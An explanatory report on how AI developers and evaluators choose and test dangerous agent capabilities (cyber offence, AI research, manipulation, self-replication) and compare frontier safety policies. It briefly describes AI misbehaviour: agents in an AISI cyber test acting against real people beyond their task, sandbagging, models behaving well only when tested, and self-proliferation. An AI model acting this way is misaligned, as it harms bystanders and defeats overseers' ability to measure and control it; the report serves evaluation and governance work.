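# Which capabilities of AI agents are dangerous enough to test for: cyber offence, autonomous AI research, manipulation and multi-agent coordination

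## What does it mean to test an AI agent for a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profit groups such as METR also run them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the scale of harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or upheaval comparable to a war between states. Separate tests cover everyday failings, such as biased or untruthful answers.

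### Agents

On its own, a large language model takes in text and produces text, and a person decides what to do with the result. Developers build an LLM agent by connecting such a model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the outcome is added to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This can continue for hours without a person stepping in. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, defined agents in its 2025 call for proposals on capability testing as systems that can pursue complex goals with limited supervision. Its example was a system that, without human help, finds and exploits a serious software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

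Severe harm usually takes many steps. An intruder who wants a company's research files has to find a way in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and stay unnoticed. A chatbot can advise on each step, but a person with some skill still has to carry it out. A capable agent could carry out every step itself. In an example testing protocol from March 2024, METR said it was worried about systems able to finish harmful tasks "without humans being the bottleneck", including agents that hire or manipulate people to do the parts they cannot do themselves. The hardest tasks in its suite, which would take a human 64 to 256 hours, included finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the machines into a botnet.

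METR acknowledged that a protocol with this focus would not catch a model that cannot act on its own but might still give advice that lets many more people cause a pandemic. Much of the debate about how to test models is about this kind of dangerous advice in biology, but the same reasoning applies to agents.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for each, because either can be present without the other. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), illustrates the difference with one model that obediently helps a malicious user and another that breaks rules while trying to be helpful.

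Testers sometimes set out to measure capability and learn about propensity instead. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test that gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task.

Risk depends on both of these, and also on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, how well the targets defend themselves, and which physical materials the harm requires. A capability score is therefore not an estimate of risk. Musheno points out, for example, that a model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges.

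Shevlane and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Testers who follow this rule don't have to predict whether a model will behave well, which they cannot do with confidence. To show that it will, they would have to check its behaviour across a huge range of situations, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. However, the rule will also flag some models that would never have hurt anyone.

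### The terms testers use

A threat model sets out the steps by which an actor could use a capability to cause a specific harm. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A person with some time and money but no relevant training uses an AI model in place of an expert adviser on weapons, follows its advice, and produces and releases a chemical or biological weapon. Testers can then identify the steps where the novice would fail without help and test the model on those steps.

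Uplift is how much better a person or group does a harmful task with the model than with the other means available, such as search engines and textbooks. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But people who can write a protocol may not be able to carry it out. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Uplift can therefore differ between tasks, so any figure for it should be reported with the task measured.

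Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that, without any change to the model, it did significantly better on some problems if the prompt led it to write out its reasoning step by step. A tester who had stopped before that discovery would have underestimated the model. Under METR's protocol, testers can check whether they have done enough by asking whether another team could quickly and predictably get a better score.

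A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects many of them. OpenAI, for instance, set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

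Developers publish such thresholds in frontier safety policies, which state which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the version METR quotes, the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Karnofsky calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not.

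### Ruling out and ruling in

An if-then commitment needs a test of whether the "if" condition has been met. The most direct test of Karnofsky's threat model would have untrained people try to build and release a weapon with an AI model's help, which nobody can run. Testers use something easier, most often a set of questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use as an adviser on a real weapon, so a low score rules out the dangerous capability. A high score shows only that the model has one ingredient of the capability, and the rest may be missing. Ruling the capability in, or showing that the model has it, takes a test nearly as demanding as the harmful act.

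In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti imagines a chief executive using increasingly demanding tests to decide whether to release a model. Failing a test is reassuring, but a pass leaves open whether the model is dangerous. AISI had experts write biology questions that a search engine could not answer, and the best models did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and free use of the internet. This was still a test of knowledge. The research company Future House then tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had failed, and they scored well below PhD researchers. The executive can release the model on that result, although the comparison was flawed because the human experts could use tools and the models could not. Even if next year's model passes, a layperson may not know what to ask it or may lack the manual skills to act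 on the answer.

Righetti proposes starting from the test that would settle the matter and working backwards. He imagines a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and perhaps three months. People would still argue about the result. Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. A reader of his post pointed out that both groups might succeed, which would be bad news about the world but would give little reason to put safeguards on the model.

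METR's protocol for agents has the same asymmetry. METR scored a model by the length of the tasks it could manage, measured in human working time. It judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, but it did not conclude that a model with a high score was likely to exceed that risk. If a model reached a level of concern, METR often advised pausing and building better tests before spending heavily on protection against dangers that might not exist.

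Using tests to rule out a dangerous capability also has weaknesses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety arguments based on low scores often rely on. The first is that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. This fails if the elicitation was poor. The second is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does, which fails if an ability arrives suddenly in a larger model. As models improve, they also stop getting low scores on the easy tests. Developers who have not built harder tests can then show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

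### Where the tests came from

This kind of testing is only a few years old. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. The team ran the same evaluation on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and outside testers also examined GPT-4's skill at cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Researchers at Google DeepMind were developing a game in which a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

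Shevlane and colleagues, a group that included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities, brought this work together in a May 2023 paper. Its table of dangerous capabilities has nine entries: cyber offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. The group called the list non-exhaustive and left out broadly useful skills such as browsing the internet. Collusion between AI systems appears outside the table, among the behaviours that tests of propensity should look for.

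Company policies followed within months. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR, which had introduced the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

### Why testers have to choose

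Shevlane and colleagues wanted a portfolio of tests that covered as many plausible threat models as possible. But each domain needs its own tests, and good ones are slow to make. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. For new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), it wanted problems that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It also preferred tests of a specific dangerous capability, such as cyber offence, to tests of a general skill, such as programming. Results from specific tests are easier to interpret, but work on one domain does little for the next, because a simulated network built to test cyber offence cannot be used to measure persuasion.

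At those prices, one project for each of the nine capabilities in the 2023 table would cost between $1.8 million and $45 million. A large AI developer could pay that, but time and expertise are harder to find. AISI built its hardest cyber test with help from a specialist security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. Outside evaluators often have limited time with a model before its release. Safety precautions also take time. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people, and several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring before most testing resumed.

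### What agents could do by late 2026

That five-month test, the most recent measure of what agents can do, uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In results AISI published in December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models worked with their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Agents were weaker where success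 is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam argues that, on his reading of data from inside OpenAI and Google, agents in everyday research work manage far shorter tasks than their benchmark scores suggest.

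## What makes a capability worrying enough to test?

When AI companies published their first capability thresholds in 2023 and 2024, they did not explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024) pointed this out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* and proposed criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities, meaning capabilities that trigger an if-then commitment. Four months later, OpenAI published its own criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

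### The published criteria

Karnofsky has five criteria. There must be a plausible threat model, meaning that an AI with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if it were released widely and without special safeguards. The potential damage must be very high, with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might emerge relatively soon. In practice he mostly considers things that some human experts can already do, and asks what would happen if anyone could copy such an expert and run the copies at scale. He assumes the AI works through a computer, as a remote employee would, so he includes hacking but not spying in person.

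He also requires that the safeguards be hard to put in place. If a quick and cheap fix removes a risk, the developer should apply it once the risk looks somewhat plausible, and doesn't need an elaborate commitment to do so. Hard safeguards include getting a model to refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy) from well-equipped spies. A severe danger with an easy fix would therefore not appear on the resulting list, so the list is not a ranking of dangers.

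Karnofsky's remaining criterion is that the description of a capability can guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test of that capability that is practical to run. The thresholds in company policies were often too vague for this. A phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leaves testers to decide how much assistance counts.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. It is net new if the same kind of actor could not have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost,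 with the tools of about 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people would feel the harm at once or no feasible measure could remedy it.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent's propensity to choose a harmful tool under pressure. The agent gets a task and two simulated tools that can both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool keeps returning errors, and the test records whether the agent turns to the harmful one as pressure grows, for instance from a deadline. The researchers chose domains with catastrophic misuse potential, a clear ethical boundary between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and capabilities that future models could feasibly acquire. The boundary matters because a grader has to know which tool was the wrong choice. It would be a poor criterion for capability tests, because an attacker and a defender looking for the same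 software flaw do much the same work.

| What the criterion concerns | Karnofsky | OpenAI | Sehwag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Plausible threat model | Plausible causal path | No separate criterion |
| Size of harm | Nontrivial chance of over $100 billion, or substantial chance of over $10 billion | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Catastrophic misuse potential |
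| Difference AI makes | Risk beyond those society already faces | Net new compared with tools of about 2021 | No separate criterion |
| Difficulty of responding | Safeguards are hard to put in place | Harm is instantaneous or irremediable | No separate criterion |
| Testing | Description can guide a limit evaluation | Tests closely track the potential for harm | Clear boundary between aligned and misaligned behaviour |
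| Timing | Might emerge relatively soon | No separate criterion | Future models could feasibly acquire it |

The lists differ most on the size of harm. A cyberattack costing $15 billion would exceed Karnofsky's lower figure but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's fixed comparison date also matters, because if testers compared each new model only with the one before it, every step could look small even as the total grew large.

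Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a method instead of a list of criteria. Staff analyse the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2024) described much the same method when it introduced the framework. Looking for the minimum reduces the amount of testing needed. If a path requires four abilities and a model clearly lacks one, the model cannot complete the path, however good it is at the other three.

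### From a harm to a threshold

These approaches combine into a five-step procedure. Biological weapons are a convenient example because the published material on them is the most detailed.

Karnofsky collected candidate harms in conversations with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes, and specialists who advise on dangerous-capability tests. Google draws its list from its own risk taxonomies, internal expertise and outside research.

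Testers trace the path to each harm by specifying who would cause it and the steps they would have to take, in order. For example, OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing enough of the biological agent), formulation and release.

**A capability is more worrying if it removes a bottleneck.** Few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. In Karnofsky's example of a novice with an AI adviser, the AI removes the bottleneck of expertise. If the bottleneck is physical, like the centrifuges in Musheno's example, better advice makes less difference. Open Philanthropy's preference for test tasks that are critical bottlenecks or necessary difficult steps follows from the same reasoning, since help with a step people already find easy doesn't change who can complete the whole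 process.

Analysts can estimate the damage a capability might do with and without safeguards, starting from past events. The COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars in lost output, so a weapon that started a pandemic could plausibly do the same. Analysts then ask how much more often such events might happen if more people were able to cause them. In principle, Karnofsky writes, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than their cost, which includes the benefits people lose while a developer delays or restricts a model. He considers this a demanding standard.

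For a basic biological weapon, Karnofsky's threshold is an AI that advises a college-educated novice as effectively as a human expert could, giving the novice a substantial chance of success. The limit evaluation would resemble the virus trial Righetti imagines, with laboratory tasks that are as difficult as the real ones but use a harmless substitute.

Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a model for testing whether AI could help a state's weapons programme. In that experiment, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the United States asked physicists who had just received their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how far a country could get without it.

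A limit evaluation may be too slow and expensive to run on every model, but it is useful even if nobody runs it. Testers can identify tasks that a model would need to be able to do to pass it, and use them as faster, cheaper tests to rule the capability out. A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but testers would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly. Agreeing on the limit evaluation in advance makes it harder for a company to respond to every bad result by asking for a more realistic test.

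OpenAI has a similar two-level system. Automated tests give quick approximations, with score levels the company sets beforehand. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts, check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. But the framework does not describe a hardest test for each threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism, that readers have to turn to the reports on individual models to learn what the tests are.

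### Fraud and software flaws compared

Karnofsky uses AI-enabled fraud as an example of a real danger that does not meet the standard for testing. The threat is plausible because an AI that holds convincing conversations could deceive many people at once. Developers would also find it hard to prevent, because a fraudulent message may look like an ordinary business email. But fraud falls short on damage, because early cases would prompt banks and other institutions to spend more on detection, including detection that uses the same AI, and this could greatly reduce the threat before the losses became too large.

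Fraud also fails to meet OpenAI's criteria, again because society has time to adapt, although applying the criteria takes some interpretation. AI-enabled fraud is plausible, and researchers could measure a model's skill at it. Fraud itself is old, but fraud at a much greater scale or lower cost could count as net new. Losses might even reach hundreds of billions of dollars over enough years and countries. But they would build up gradually and banks could respond, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy.

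Automated vulnerability discovery is a stronger candidate for testing. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Karnofsky's threshold is an AI that dramatically accelerates the discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and exploits. Attackers could then acquire new exploits faster than software makers could repair the flaws. His example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If such exploits became far more common and defences did not keep up, annual damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars. Safeguards are difficult because they would have to withstand state-backed groups. In the limit evaluation, vulnerability researchers would get early access to the AI and guidance on using it, and testers would see whether the researchers found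 and exploited flaws at a much higher rate.

Karnofsky's remaining requirement was that the capability might arrive soon, and it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

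Vulnerability discovery also meets most of OpenAI's criteria. An attack can do its damage before anyone repairs the flaw, and in 2021 nobody could have found exploits at this rate without a large staff of specialists. The severity criterion is the hardest to meet, since it would take at least twenty attacks the size of NotPetya to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI relies on a worse scenario, in which a single actor with exploits for all kinds of software breaks into military or industrial systems.

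A calculation shows why defenders' response matters so much. Every figure is invented for illustration except the $10 billion for NotPetya. "Expected loss" means each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over one year.

| Illustrative figures for one year | AI-enabled fraud | Vulnerability discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if nobody responds | $20 billion | $30 billion (three attacks the size of NotPetya) |
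| Share that banks or software makers prevent | 90% | One third |
| Expected loss that remains | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss that the AI developer's safeguards then prevent (75% of the remainder) | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Cost of those safeguards, including lost benefits | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net benefit of the safeguards | −$3.5 billion | $10 billion |

Most of the gap between the two threats comes from the assumption about defenders. If software makers could prevent more than about 78% of the damage from new exploits, the developer's safeguards would cost more than they saved. Software makers could plausibly do this by using the same AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Karnofsky concedes that vulnerability discovery alone does not clearly pose a major risk, and that the case for including it is probably weaker than the case for some of his other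 candidates. He also noted in 2024 that damage from large cyberattacks appeared to be falling over time.

Rare catastrophes can reverse the result again. Suppose software makers prevent 90% of ordinary attacks, leaving an expected loss of $3 billion, but there is also a 1% chance of a $500 billion attack on power grids. That chance adds $5 billion to the expected loss, bringing it to $8 billion. If the safeguards prevent three quarters of that loss, they save $6 billion and are worth their cost. Fraud has no obvious equivalent of the attack on power grids. Because a rare catastrophe can change the result this much, there is good reason to ask about its chance, as Karnofsky does, as well as about typical losses.

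### When one domain stands for another

Even a short list can require more tests than anyone has time to build, so testers sometimes test one domain in place of several. Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another capability on it would give early warning of them. His main example of an early warning is AI research. An AI that could do research on robotics or surveillance might also be dangerous, but he sees some reason to expect models to become good at AI research first. Developers are trying to make them good at it, experiments give results quickly, and the work requires little physical presence. Open Philanthropy makes the same argument and adds that developers have a lot of relevant training data.

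If this is right, a model that cannot do AI research probably cannot do original research in chemistry or weapons design either, so tests of AI research can give some reassurance about all three. Karnofsky thinks this would justify prioritising them even for someone who doubts that automated AI research is dangerous in itself. Long research projects also require planning and handling unexpected problems, so he expects the tests to reveal something about those general abilities and about whether models can do complex work together.

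A proxy of this kind can only rule a capability out. Doing well at AI research doesn't show that a model can run a chemistry project, where experiments are slower and someone has to handle the materials. The proxy also fails if the dangerous capability arrives before the ability to do AI research. Specialised biological design tools, which Karnofsky mentions as a possible subject for further thresholds, could become dangerous without being able to do any AI research, and testers who relied on the proxy would miss them.

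OpenAI groups biological and chemical weapons in a single category. It gives priority to tests of biological capability, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as a proxy for chemical capability. Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not show that a model with low scores in biology would be equally unhelpful to someone making a chemical weapon, which the proxy assumes.

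Some domains are listed because they would make other dangers worse. Sehwag and colleagues added self-proliferation, in which a model copies, modifies or deploys itself without human oversight, to the established domains of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. They argue that it could amplify every other threat. Google similarly describes AI research as a risk factor in several paths to harm. Such a domain needs its own tests, because good results on biology or cybersecurity tests would not show whether a model could copy itself.

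### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable can exclude capabilities that are dangerous but hard to test. In 2025, for example, it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to what it calls Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not meet its criteria. It cited the physical obstacles to building a weapon and said that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The obstacles are a reason to think the risk is lower, but the secrecy only limits what a private company can find out. A government laboratory might be able to run the tests that OpenAI cannot.

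The Research Categories also include sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use, for example by hiding what it can do. Leaving sandbagging unmeasured is a problem because it could make the results in every other domain unreliable. OpenAI plans to respond by finding elicitation methods that overcome it, or else by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

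One reply is that a threshold nobody can measure cannot trigger action. If a company makes an if-then commitment without a test for the "if", it has to decide each case as it arises, perhaps under pressure to release the model. Karnofsky would have the same difficulty if nobody could describe a limit evaluation for a capability.

This reply is convincing about thresholds but less convincing as a guide to research spending, because good tests exist only where someone has already funded them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked domains as those with mature evaluations. A neglected domain could therefore stay off the list for lack of good tests, and its absence from the list could keep those tests from being developed. The Research Categories partly address this problem, since OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them.

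A test also does not have to be precise to be useful, because a developer can act on a result that leaves the question open. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It did not conclude that the model had reached it until more than three weeks later. In the meantime, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI applied its strictest security controls to work involving Astra and kept much of that work paused until it met the new standard.

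Developers can sometimes measure a capability without a purpose-built test. Google may judge whether its models are close to automating AI research by looking at how much they speed up its own research. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into this than Google does, so its experience should be a reasonable guide. This would not work for biological weapons, because Google is not trying to make them.

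Another option is to set thresholds on a general measure of ability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate and would avoid some arguments about which domains to include. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network, so developers would still need tests for specific harms to decide which safeguards to apply.

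OpenAI's criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable raises a different problem, because a slow harm meets it only if no feasible remedy exists. A gradual loss of trust in elections might not qualify, since people could in theory restore it. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in the same revision. A sensible argument for the criterion is that testing before release is most valuable where there will be no second chance, whereas a developer can notice harm that builds up slowly and change the model.

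That argument assumes someone will notice the harm in time. Slow harms often have several causes, and people may argue for years about how much AI contributed. Applying the criterion also requires judging in advance whether a remedy will be feasible, which is at least as uncertain as estimating damage. OpenAI reads the criterion fairly broadly. It tracks AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk, although faster research hurts nobody directly and the severe harms OpenAI has in mind are hard to predict. An equally broad reading could cover some slower harms too.

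A competitor's release does not move the comparison date for the "net new" criterion, so it does not take a capability off the list, but it can lead to weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the competitor. Google also considers what other publicly available models can do.

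### How much judgement the lists involve

Applying these criteria takes judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Karnofsky says much the same about his own list, which he based on informal damage estimates and discussions with experts. Most of his candidates had been through some initial threat modelling, but none of that work had led to an in-depth public report. He expected that further analysis might shorten or extend the list.

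He did not blame companies for publishing thresholds without explaining them, because thorough research on every threshold could have taken years while models kept improving. He suggested getting better estimates by asking panels of specialists and experienced forecasters, or by building models with explicit assumptions, as economists do to estimate the social cost of carbon emissions. He also proposed laboratory trials in which human experts advise novices, to find out how much an equally good AI adviser would help.

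In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August, after the Astra results and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had concluded it needed a broader approach, because the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

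The similarity between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not written independently. Karnofsky discussed if-then commitments with people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. Open Philanthropy drew on his priorities for its own list, and OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta's policy. Karnofsky also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to say which way this would influence him, since strict thresholds are expensive for AI companies but voluntary ones may help them avoid stricter laws. Readers can judge his criteria for themselves, but he published only brief reasons for the damage estimates behind the list.

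## Which capabilities do companies and governments put on their lists?

AI developers' safety policies most often cover biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research, according to METR's December 2025 comparison of policies from the twelve companies that had published one. Some policies also cover large-scale persuasion, models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, or autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running.

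The table below starts from METR's comparison and adds two documents. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its second document in the table, in 2026 to meet its legal duties. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the areas covered at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The last two rows are regulation. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a state law on the most advanced models. A dash means that the document does not name the capability as a separate area.

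| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber offence | AI research | Manipulation | Self-replication or loss of control | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Named, but probably without a threshold | Yes | – | Through AI research | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Under study, not tracked | – |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, without tiers | Yes | – |
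| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Within advanced autonomy | – | Advanced autonomy | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Magic | Biological only | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| G42 | Biological only | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
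| Naver | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |

Eleven of the twelve companies cover chemical or biological weapons. Ten cover cyber offence, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six cover AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover manipulation in the policies that METR compared, and no company lists collusion.

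### Entries that look the same

A developer with an entry in the table has named a danger, but may not have decided how much of the capability would be too much. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds when METR made its comparison. xAI's position is less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds.

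Policies that list the same danger may still differ on who would cause it. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the lower weapons threshold if it significantly helped people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reached the upper one if it substantially helped a state weapons programme that had its own expert teams. A model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production process for a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to the equipment. Microsoft considers both the person's skill and whether the weapon is new. A model reaches its "High" level if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education who is making a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert who is making a new one.

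These differences affect which tests a company needs. A trial with novices, like the one Righetti imagines, would provide a lot of evidence about whether a model has reached Anthropic's lower threshold, but very little about whether it has reached the upper one.

### Revisions in 2026

Three of the largest developers changed their policies in 2026 or announced that they would. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a comprehensive rewrite, in February and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Under the new policy, the company publishes both roadmaps with safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

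It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has a formal threshold for cyber offence. METR listed cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. But there is no mention of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's public log of changes, which describes several revisions to its thresholds for weapons and AI research. The log is not the policy itself, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic names cyber offence as a danger without specifying a level of capability that would trigger stronger safeguards. If so, an Anthropic model as capable as OpenAI's Astra would not automatically trigger any safeguard under the policy. The company could still choose to act, and version 3.1 makes explicit that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

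On loss of control, Anthropic's policy in force in early February 2026 applied if a model crossed the lower of the company's two AI research thresholds. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

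Google issued a new edition of its framework in 2026, so version 3.0, which METR compared, is no longer the latest. Version 3.0 kept the acceleration of AI research on its list of dangers but described it less exactly than the previous version had. The previous version gave progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a worrying acceleration, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates", as Stelling and colleagues point out.

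OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it rated Astra as Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be the latest one published.

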